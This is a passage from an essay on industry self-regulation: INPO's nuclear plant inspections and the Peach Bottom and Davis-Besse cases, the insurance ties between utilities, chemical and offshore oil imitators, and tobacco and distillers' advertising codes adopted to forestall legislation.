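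Utility executives also had reason to fear Congress and the regulator. A letter from the NRC (1979) records that at a House hearing in November 1979, a congressman asked what would happen to the industry if Congress turned the Kemeny recommendations into law. The NRC had begun to take an interest in how utilities managed their plants, and Walker found that executives hoped better management would keep the government out of it. At the end of the 1980 meeting, Lee, who was presenting a body for self-regulation, also lobbied the NRC by complaining about its planned new requirements, which by one estimate would take 13,000 years of staff time to carry out. INPO later separated self-regulation from lobbying more firmly. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, a later INPO president, insisted that the institute could not act as an advocate for the industry.

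The founders were thus only partly trying to forestall regulation, and they had limited success, since the NRC imposed many new requirements after the accident. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, warned them that industry groups sometimes protect their worst members instead of setting high standards.

### Inspections and grades

INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, and helped set up inspection teams in the navy. He planned to judge plants against the best practice in the industry instead of a legal minimum. Bradford doubted that it would always be clear which standard was stricter. One emissions limit is stricter than another if the number is lower, but two ways of running a control room may differ without either being stricter, and a utility might then have to satisfy two inspectors who disagreed.

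INPO calls its inspections evaluations. At first, teams of six to eight people spent one or two weeks at a plant. By 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who came for a single inspection and could not work for the utility under review.

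The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It then takes another week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. It watches operators handle simulated emergencies and observes real start-ups and shutdowns when it can. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim only to meet the items on a list.

An inspector's field notes from 1985, which the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company later sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988), include the broad objective that managers should monitor and improve work at the plant. The inspector found that managers were not involved enough in daily work and recommended that they watch operators and maintenance crews more often and follow up on the problems they saw. A specific rule, such as a time limit for closing a valve, would be easier to enforce but wouldn't have caught this weakness.

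INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of plants received a 1, 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5, which INPO had last given in the late 1980s, was supposed to lead to a shutdown.

### Training, accidents and advice

INPO also accredits utilities' training programmes. Wilkinson planned to analyse what each job required and then check whether the courses taught it, but he left utilities free to design their own courses. INPO later set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training to do this work, and by 2010 it reviewed the programmes every two years.

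INPO also tries to learn from accidents and near misses. Trouble at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, but the industry had no reliable way to pass on such lessons. Under the 1980 plan, INPO and an industry research centre would each read every event report that a plant filed with the NRC. If either found a lesson for other plants, each utility would have to report how it had responded, and INPO's inspectors would check. INPO now posts lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

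INPO offers assistance visits to plants that need help. It sends specialists, sometimes with executives from other utilities, to work on a particular weakness such as maintenance. After a poor grade, it also sends a small team to check on progress. These visits make INPO more useful to a struggling plant than an inspector who only finds fault, but they also mean that INPO later has to grade work it advised on.

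### The closed meeting of chief executives

Each year, usually in November, INPO holds a conference for the heads of the utilities. INPO's president takes the chief executives, of whom there were 26 in 2010, into a private room and reveals the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has received a 4 has to explain it to the others. Those with low grades usually describe what they are doing about the problem, and the others may offer to lend them staff. At a larger dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former head of nuclear operations at one large utility compared to an Academy Award.

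Walker quotes a scholar who called this approach "management by embarrassment". It puts pressure on the people who control the budget. A plant manager may already know that maintenance is poor but lack the money to fix it, while the chief executive may not find out until other chief executives do. INPO's early inspections found that senior managers were often unaware of safety problems at their own plants.

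### Hostages of each other

Embarrassment counts for more because the executives have a stake in one another's plants. Rees named *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for their common fate. Even a utility that ran its own reactors perfectly could suffer for an accident elsewhere, and it couldn't easily leave the industry, since a reactor is expensive and impossible to move. Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews and concluded that the companies had united partly "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

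Common fate gives each utility a reason to want the others inspected, but a utility may still be tempted to free-ride, for example by skimping on training. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, points out that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. INPO therefore has to rely on gradually increasing pressure. It writes to the chief executive, then meets him privately, then takes the matter to his board. It can also threaten the utility's insurance or involve the NRC.

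Mike Wallace, a former utility executive, recalls that some member companies challenged INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority, according to his slides from a talk, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011).

### How insurance ties the utilities together

After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by the companies it insures. Its first policy covered the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident. As planned in 1980, the policy would pay nothing for six months, then $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year. The full payout of about $156 million would use up a year's premiums from roughly 92 reactors, at about $1.7 million per reactor. NEIL could also charge its members an extra premium after an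 accident. One executive told the NRC that he naturally wanted his fellow members to be as good as he was.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a careless utility puts other companies' money at risk as well as their reputations. The law limits what a plant's owner has to pay if an accident harms the public, but since 1975 it has also made the owners of other reactors contribute once the damages exceed the plant's own insurance. Their maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor at first and $63 million after 1988.

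From the start, the founders wanted to use insurance to enforce INPO's judgements. Selby expected that a utility would have to take part in INPO to get cover, but lawyers warned that this might break antitrust law, so NEIL began without the condition. By 2010 NEIL had a less direct rule, under which a member that left INPO had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equally good oversight. No company had tried to leave. If one had, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling its cover.

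This gives INPO something close to a power to exclude, although the insurer holds it. NEIL's staff can also read the grades at INPO's offices, and plants with good grades pay lower premiums. A small discount, however, would hardly influence a company that was losing far more from a badly run plant.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early test was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The table shows what INPO and the NRC each did.

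| | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | Warned the two top executives of declining performance | |
| January 1986 | Criticised "unacceptably low" standards; gave the plant a 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised management in a formal assessment; asked the chief executive to come to Washington |
| November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | NRC chairman met the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Ordered a shutdown |
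| August–September 1987 | Told a committee of the board that any improvement was unlikely to last | Questioned the recovery plan, then rejected the company's account of the causes at a public meeting |
| Autumn 1987 | Gave the plant a 5 again | |
| January 1988 | Wrote to the board committee and asked the company to inform outsiders | |
| 1988 | | Proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators |
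| April 1989 | | Voted 3–0 to allow a restart |

The reactors stayed in service for more than a year after INPO gave the plant its lowest grade in January 1986, and INPO's further efforts didn't change how the company ran the plant. INPO inspected again ahead of schedule, sent a team to check on progress, and wrote repeatedly to the chief executive, James Everett. After operators mishandled control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, INPO's president, Zack Pate, met Everett and Austin privately. Pate was worried that the company hadn't trained its operators on similar mistakes at other plants.

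The decisive information came from outsiders. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make its control-room staff more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers complained to management, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the tip to 24 March. A week later the commission gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running, as the other was already out of service for refuelling.

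*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate himself attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. The shutdown order also cited managers' failure to correct problems, but the NRC had identified those problems itself. The NRC found that operators had slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. That period began around the time INPO improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4. INPO's inspectors had correctly seen that supervision was weak, but they had missed its worst result, the sleeping and inattentive operators.

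INPO had more influence on what followed. The company blamed the operators and replaced the plant's managers, while Pate argued that head office was at fault. In September 1987 Austin told him that an outside consultant had found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the head of the consulting firm told Pate that they were not, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. The NRC reached the same view as Pate, and one of its senior officials telephoned a member of an industry panel that INPO had set up to advise on the recovery. By then INPO and the NRC were pressing the company together.

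That December INPO asked for the company's internal interviews about the sleeping. Austin refused at first, and Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. INPO could not legally force him to hand them over, but he finally let one of its managers read them at head office. According to at least one interviewee, everyone in the control room had once been asleep, operators had held rubber-band fights, and licensed staff had played video games.

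Pate set all this out in a 12-page letter to the board's special committee on 11 January 1988. He called the behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and wrote that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and to the leaders of the NRC. This was far more threatening than another poor grade, because all of them would know what INPO had told the company's executives since 1985.

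Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, by September.

Walker credits INPO with getting the board to replace the company's leaders. The timing supports him, but much of the influence of INPO's letter came from the NRC's order. The company could not restart the plant without the commission's approval, and it had already failed to persuade the commission that the operators were the main problem. With two reactors idle, the board had a strong reason to remove executives whom both INPO and the NRC distrusted. INPO's warnings to the same executives in 1986, while the plant was still running, had achieved little.

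Pate and the NRC disagreed about oversight. The company had responded to the commission's criticism by adding layers of it, including quality inspectors on every shift. Pate thought these were excessive and would weaken the managers who were supposed to be responsible. He pointed out that the General Electric engineers had been an outside check of this kind and had probably made the operators behave worse. But those engineers also exposed the problem, which is a good argument for keeping some people in a plant who don't report to its usual managers.

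### Who gets to see the grades

Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that he expected the results of INPO's evaluations to become part of the public record. Lee then said that each utility would decide for itself, and that every company he had asked intended to publish. By 2010, however, INPO gave its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, apart from what it let NEIL read and the serious problems it reported to the NRC.

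Confidentiality makes people more willing to talk. A shift supervisor may admit a mistake to an operator from another plant, but not if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer will read about it. Chief executives are also more likely to accept blunt criticism in front of their peers if it stays private. INPO depends on this cooperation more than the NRC does because it cannot compel anyone to provide information. Publishing every grade would encourage utilities to dispute their grades rather than discuss the reasons for them.

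INPO's secrecy keeps people who live near the plants from learning about their problems. In January 1986 Peach Bottom's neighbours did not know that the plant had the worst possible grade, though the executives of Philadelphia Electric did. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Walsh, the co-chair of another group, which wanted to close a reactor in New York State, complained in a letter to officials that an industry body was eliminating scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

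GAO auditors found the situation less alarming in 1991, when they saw no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had sometimes decided not to warn the industry about a safety problem because INPO had already done so privately, which meant the public didn't receive the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notice each time, even if it repeated INPO's. This would tell the public about the hazard while keeping INPO's interviews and grades confidential.

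Public access to the evaluations is harder to arrange. GAO had earlier suggested that the NRC obtain copies of all INPO's reports. The commission declined, saying that it could already read them, join INPO's inspections and get briefings from its managers. That may be enough for a regulator, but outsiders have to trust that the regulator acts on what it reads. At Peach Bottom the NRC also met the chief executive privately in November 1986, so the public could not follow all of its dealings with the company.

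## Whether the nuclear institute made plants safer, and whether other industries could copy it

American reactors have run far more reliably since INPO began inspecting them, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-member plants in the country to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and later about half of the reactors changed owners.

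### The record since 1980

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its maximum output that the median plant was able to produce | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) |
| Automatic shutdowns at the median plant | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Average automatic shutdowns per reactor | 0.64 (fiscal 1999) | 0.29 (fiscal 2008) |
| Reactors that produced over 90% of their maximum output across three years | 2 (1992–94) | 54 of 92 (2022–24) |

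The first two rows come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). It was published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, but other sources show the same trend. The third row is from *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, and the fourth is from the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*.

*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) reports 41 unplanned shutdowns in 2022, manual and automatic, or fewer than one for every two reactors. More serious problems are rarer. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average number of significant events a year has been almost zero for more than 25 years, and INPO counted none in 2018.

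Most of these figures measure reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Sudden shutdowns strain a reactor's safety systems, so having fewer of them is better. But a plant that delays stopping for an inspection also scores well, at least until equipment fails.

Severe accidents are too rare to show whether the institute made plants safer. In 1985 an NRC commissioner cited the agency's estimate of about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within 20 years. If that estimate was right and the risk never fell, there was still about a one in four chance of no severe accident in the next 40 years.

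### Rules, experience and demand

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed its own inspectors at every site, required plants to report serious events immediately and published more about each plant's performance. These changes reached all the plants at roughly the same time as INPO's inspections. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit both INPO and the NRC with making operating procedures more uniform and don't try to separate their effects.

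Devanney, a writer who favours nuclear power, argues that plants would run just as well without the NRC, because INPO's inspectors know more and have a stake in the result. Evidence on the NRC's inspectors suggests otherwise. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the agency tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices, and that doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but INPO was also inspecting all of these plants, so the NRC's inspectors were apparently adding something that INPO's did not.

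Operators also learned by doing the job. Taylor and Wolak describe a 1996 analysis of how likely a plant was to have an unplanned outage after running for a given time. The risk fell as each plant got older, both before and after Three Mile Island, but faster after the accident, which experience alone doesn't explain. The improvement was largest at the plants that had been worst, as it ought to be if INPO's pressure on low-graded plants worked. However, the worst performers in any group tend to improve somewhat anyway, because part of their bad record was bad luck.

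Devanney attributes much of the rise in output in the 1980s to demand, since utilities had built more plants than they initially needed. This is less convincing because, as Taylor and Wolak point out, a reactor costs so little to run that its owner will nearly always run it when it is available. And the 62.7% in the table measures what plants could produce, regardless of demand.

### Plants sold to competing owners

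Starting in 1999, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. A utility with regulated prices could usually recover its costs from customers, but the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker 2011) reports that economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10-point rise in operating efficiency, which came mainly from plants spending fewer days out of service. Each extra hour of operation earned about $120,000 in profit.

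The reactor sales can't explain the improvement between 1980 and 2000, because they had barely begun, but competition may have made plants less safe later. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at those that stayed under price regulation, which removes nationwide trends. It also adjusted for differences in size and technology.

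The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman answered their objections in a 2019 comment. There is fairly good evidence that the sales did not make plants noticeably less safe, but only weak evidence that they made them safer.

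Both groups of plants belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so comparing them can't measure what either body achieved. But Hausman's explanation, that owners avoid unsafe events because an extended shutdown costs them profits, depends on a regulator willing to shut plants down. Hausman warned that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant about to close.

High electricity prices can also tempt an owner to keep a reactor running despite a safety concern. Taylor and Wolak note that a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, while the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. An owner who shut down a reactor on such a day would lose a great deal of money.

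### Davis-Besse

Both the institute and the NRC missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the lids of reactors of the plant's type, and its staff drafted an order for the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

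The acid had been corroding the steel for years. INPO's inspectors would have visited at least once in that time, and the NRC had inspectors based at the site, but neither group recognised the corrosion. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The plant stayed shut for two years.

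Critics had accused the NRC of deferring to the industry well before this. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, from the mid-1990s, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The group found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. Some of those decisions may have been justified, since a study can show that a suspected danger is small. A more worrying finding was that plants had yet to make 76 high-priority improvements, some of them for issues the NRC had settled as early as 1978.

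INPO has faced similar criticism. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether a body the industry pays for can be impartial. But industry fees also paid for nearly all of the NRC's budget, and it was the NRC, the public agency, that decided to let the Davis-Besse plant keep running.

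The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that by the end of 2019 every operating reactor was in the NRC's best performance category. The plants may well have deserved that rating, but Davis-Besse's record had also looked good, and a top rating gives little warning of problems when every plant receives it.

### Why the model is hard to copy

*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a talk by former INPO head James Ellis, discusses why other industries hadn't managed to copy INPO (Ellis 2015). Ellis pointed to Three Mile Island, a single crisis that changed the whole industry. The utilities also served separate regions and competed little. They used essentially identical technology, so a lesson from one plant was useful at the next, and they had few trade secrets to hide from inspectors. Ellis also credited William Lee's strong leadership and an ultimatum that made membership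 mandatory.

Some of these conditions look less important than Ellis suggests. The technology was never very uniform. ANS describes many American plants as one of a kind, built to their owners' wishes, and Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that this variety made the American industry slower to learn than the French one. About half of the reactors began to face competition after 1999, without any clear loss of safety. But INPO was 20 years old by then, so this shows only that an established institute can survive competition, and rivals might still find it hard to start one.

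The utilities were not a close community before the accident either. Officials told Rees that each one had behaved like an island or an independent barony, which suggests that much of the cohesion came later.

Taylor and Wolak add a condition missing from Ellis's list, which is that the country can do without the industry. The country could generate its electricity without nuclear power, so a bad accident at one plant might have closed them all. Banks also damage one another when they fail, but nobody expects a government to abolish banking. Common fate therefore disciplines an industry less when people can't easily give up its product. Chemicals and oil are closer to banking in this respect.

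### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care through its trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Companies had good reason to fear for their shared reputation, because the leak had also lowered the share prices of chemical firms other than Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant. But members monitored themselves for the first decade, so a firm could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it.

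King and Lenox found that members polluted more than non-members, but a few large, cleaner firms did join, and the evidence that members cut their emissions more slowly was weak, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Lenox suggests that some of the dirtier firms joined to hide a poor record, and that membership may have protected them in court by showing that they followed normal industry practice.

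Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, using a statistical method meant to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase roughly equalled four years of lost progress.

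In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or more than two thirds. The contrast makes sense if firms were mainly protecting a shared reputation, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice a plant's routine emissions.

The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. Both sets of emissions results cover the programme before that change, so they are a poor guide to how it works now, but they are evidence on whether peer pressure alone is enough. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the programme's success more to executives pressuring one another at meetings than to the threat of expulsion. Lenox doubts that such informal pressure kept bad performers out in the early 1990s, and the emissions data support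 that doubt.

### Offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated it wanted the oil industry to set up an institute like INPO. It had evidence that companies could operate more safely. Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in the American offshore industry as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

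The commission put part of the blame on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and was also its main lobbyist. The Interior Department had long adopted API's standards as federal regulations. One industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could already meet. API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every company to run a complete safety management system. When the rig exploded, there were no federal rules for the pressure test its crew had misread, and no meaningful ones for testing the cement in the well.

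The new institute therefore had to be separate from API. The commission wanted it to audit companies, starting with the riskiest wells, using its own experts and staff on loan from the industry. It also suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. The National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023) lists a further proposal that the government require companies with new leases to join the institute or accept audits. This would have given the institute a strong power to exclude, since nobody can drill in the government-controlled seabed without a lease.

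The commission admitted that oil would be harder to organise than nuclear power. Offshore companies range from global giants to small independents, they drill in many different places, and they don't want competitors to see their technology. Unlike reactor owners, they don't pay for one another's accidents. The law capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, with exceptions for cases such as gross negligence. Attempts in Congress to raise the cap stalled, partly because small operators feared they couldn't afford the insurance.

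In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside API, against the commission's advice. The Center accredits the outside auditors of companies' safety systems, but the audits are compulsory only because the Interior Department later required them. In 2016 a National Academies committee on offshore safety culture was still calling for an independent safety organisation with no lobbying role.

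### What the nuclear industry had

Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so a badly run company couldn't save money by staying out, and no company could improve its reputation just by joining. Responsible Care had neither advantage. INPO also sent trained inspectors to the plants, while the chemical association at first took its members' word. INPO worked only on safety, but both imitators belonged to trade associations that also lobbied for their members and so would find it awkward to tell one that its plant was dangerous.

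INPO had the backing of an agency that could close a reactor and an insurer that could make it very difficult to run one. The chemical association had nothing comparable to use against a member that ignored its codes. The government had that kind of power over offshore oil companies but didn't use it to make them join an independent institute.

The electricity industry's handling of coal ash, the toxic residue from burning coal, offers a rough test of how much these arrangements matter. Utilities that opposed regulation of the ash relied on a voluntary plan that their industry group had drawn up, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO.

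## Codes adopted to keep laws away: tobacco and alcohol advertising

The utilities' coal-ash plan did not prevent the spill in Tennessee, but it may have helped to delay regulation. It counts as forestalling only if the firms adopted it for that purpose. The term covers both strict and empty codes, whether or not they succeeded in stopping a law.

It is hard to prove why an industry adopted a code. Internal documents are the best evidence, because executives write things to one another that they would not tell legislators. Weak monitoring and rules that cost firms little suggest that the firms mainly wanted a code to show to legislators, though a code can also cost little because the firms already behaved well. Timing is also evidence when a code closely follows a bill or a draft rule, but a scandal may have prompted both.

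Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, but nobody has a similar archive for brewers or distillers. Tobacco companies may look more calculating than others partly because outsiders can read their files.

### The cigarette code of 1964

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the FTC proposed to require a health warning on every pack and in every advertisement (Klebe, 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*). Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, counts at least five cigarette bills already before congressional committees.

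In March the industry's lawyers told the FTC that the companies had been working on an advertising code for some time. Nine manufacturers announced the code that spring. TIME magazine called it "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls, and reported that the companies had first checked with the Justice Department about antitrust law. The companies had begun discussing a code before the Surgeon General's report came out, but by then some of the bills were nearly a year old.

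Fear of losing customers explains the cigarette advertising code less well than the threat of legislation does. TIME's *Tobacco* (1964) reports that shipments fell to 29 billion cigarettes in February 1964 but recovered to 44 billion in April, almost 5% more than a year earlier. The companies still went ahead with the code, which took effect on 1 January 1965.

The code kept advertisements out of comic books, college newspapers, and programmes and publications aimed mainly at people under 21. Models had to be, and look, at least 25. Athletes could not appear as smokers, and no advertisement could present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. Companies had to submit their advertisements in advance to an administrator with no financial interest in the industry, who could fine them up to $100,000 for each violation. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New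 Jersey, as administrator.

On paper, this was stronger enforcement than most industry codes have had. But the rules did not require a warning in advertisements, the measure the companies feared most. Bowman Gray, the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, argued that such a warning "would subvert the purpose of advertising". The companies accepted only the milder restrictions, as one would expect if they were trying to forestall legislation. However, in limiting advertising's appeal to the young, they were following the FTC's own suggestion of a voluntary code.

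The code did not satisfy the FTC, which ordered the warnings in June 1964. Lobbying worked better than the code, and a House committee persuaded the FTC to wait. In 1965 Congress passed an act that required a warning on packs but stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until July 1969. Some legislators who had sponsored bills against the industry praised the code, which may have helped, but members from tobacco states would have fought the FTC even without the code.

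### How Meyner applied the code

Meyner was stricter than some in the trade had expected. He judged the overall impression of an advertisement as well as its words, and he barred descriptive words for filters, presumably because they implied a health benefit. By December 1964 he was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day, and he said he had required changes in most of the advertisements for more than 150 brands.

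Most of the changes to cigarette advertisements under the code were small. Kent stopped calling its filter "Micronite", and Chesterfield replaced its mountain climbers with calmer people, including a pottery maker and a farmer. The "Marlboro Country" campaign lost only a mention of the "Selectrate" filter, although *TIME* had suggested that the Marlboro men might have to go. Pall Mall's advertisements stayed the same. Pontius concluded that the code had not changed the main thrust of cigarette advertising, but his comparison covered only the first months.

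The code took some information away from smokers. American Tobacco had been printing the tar and nicotine content of its Carlton cigarettes on the pack, but stopped in December 1964 to comply with Meyner's reading of the code. In March 1966 the FTC decided that factual statements of tar and nicotine were acceptable after all. Lorillard resigned from the code a few days later, reportedly to prepare a low-tar brand. Meyner refused to follow the FTC, so the code was suppressing facts that the regulator wanted smokers to have. By May, however, American Tobacco was printing Carlton's figures again. Researchers later found that smokers of low-tar brands tended to compensate by inhaling more.

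Lorillard's departure also showed that a company could avoid the $100,000 fine by leaving. Meyner had no power over broadcasters or shops, so he could not keep a former member's cigarettes off the market. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996), found that the industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting it, and left it out of a revised code in 1990. They also found that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions, while citing the code for decades as a reason not to regulate the industry.

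### Leaving radio and television

In June 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also carry a significant number of anti-smoking messages. The ratio was about one message to three commercials, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

No company acting alone could end the anti-smoking messages. Suppose five equal companies together run 3,000 commercials, so stations must air 1,000 anti-smoking messages. A company that withdraws loses all 600 of its commercials but removes only 200 of the messages, and its rivals keep advertising. If all five withdraw, stations no longer have to air the messages.

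The legal threat was also growing. An industry assessment compiled in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) counted more than 13 bills in Congress and described the outlook for 1969, when the limit on the FTC would expire, as "far less optimistic". The FCC's *In the Matter of Amendment of Part*, a notice issued early in 1969, proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television.

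On 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the cigarette industry was willing to stop advertising on television and radio (date from the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*). The companies would stop at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. In return, the FCC and FTC promised to drop proposals of their own, TIME's *Tobacco* (1969) reported.

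Congress then turned the offer into law. President Nixon signed the act on 1 April 1970, and the commercials ended after New Year's Day 1971, a date chosen to let broadcasters sell advertising during that day's football games. The law bound every manufacturer, so none could return to television while the others stayed away, and it put new brands at a disadvantage. It also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in other advertisements before July 1971 and limited state regulation.

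The companies made a substantial concession by giving up a great deal of advertising. But once the ban began, the FCC ruled that stations no longer had to carry anti-smoking messages, and they aired considerably fewer. Doron, a political scientist, points out that cigarette consumption had been falling before 1971 and then began to rise. The loss of the messages may have contributed to the rise, though one national trend isn't enough to separate its effect from other causes.

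Another episode from 1970 shows that voluntary action to avoid a rule can get results when the demand is specific. That August, the FTC proposed requiring cigarette companies to state tar and nicotine content in their advertisements. Klebe reports that it suspended the rule when the companies agreed to do so voluntarily. Anyone could check whether an advertisement included the figures, whereas Meyner had needed to judge whether a couple in a photograph looked too successful.

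### What the companies wrote to each other

Documents from other countries give more direct evidence of motive. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, cites a British American Tobacco memo of a 1969 meeting. According to the memo, German manufacturers would give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great, which is the calculation assumed in the models of forestalling.

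In Lebanon, health officials discussed an advertising ban with American experts in 2000. Tobacco industry representatives then planned to approach the health ministry informally, suggest programmes to prevent youth smoking, list marketing practices they could give up, and revise their voluntary code to match. Their plan included little about whether fewer children would smoke. They hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many years, according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

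The industry had promoted a similar code in India before the health ministry introduced an advertising bill in December 1994. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that managers at three multinational companies helped to develop the code. India's advertising standards council offered stricter rules, which would have banned celebrity testimonials, but the industry's institute rejected them. This suggests the companies wanted more than a credible outside body to police them.

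### The distillers' long silence

American distillers followed a much more expensive rule, keeping their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, so they had good reason to fear new restrictions. They still followed the rule as that danger faded, although brewers and winemakers had never accepted it and advertised on both radio and television.

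Seagram broke the distillers' rule against television advertising in 1996 by running whisky commercials in Texas, and that November the distillers' trade association dropped the rule. President Clinton objected, but no law followed. The same year, the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices, which made a law banning spirits commercials harder to defend in court. The rule had lasted for decades, so distillers evidently didn't abandon it as soon as the threat of legislation weakened. Habit and broadcasters' reluctance to carry the advertisements probably helped sustain it.

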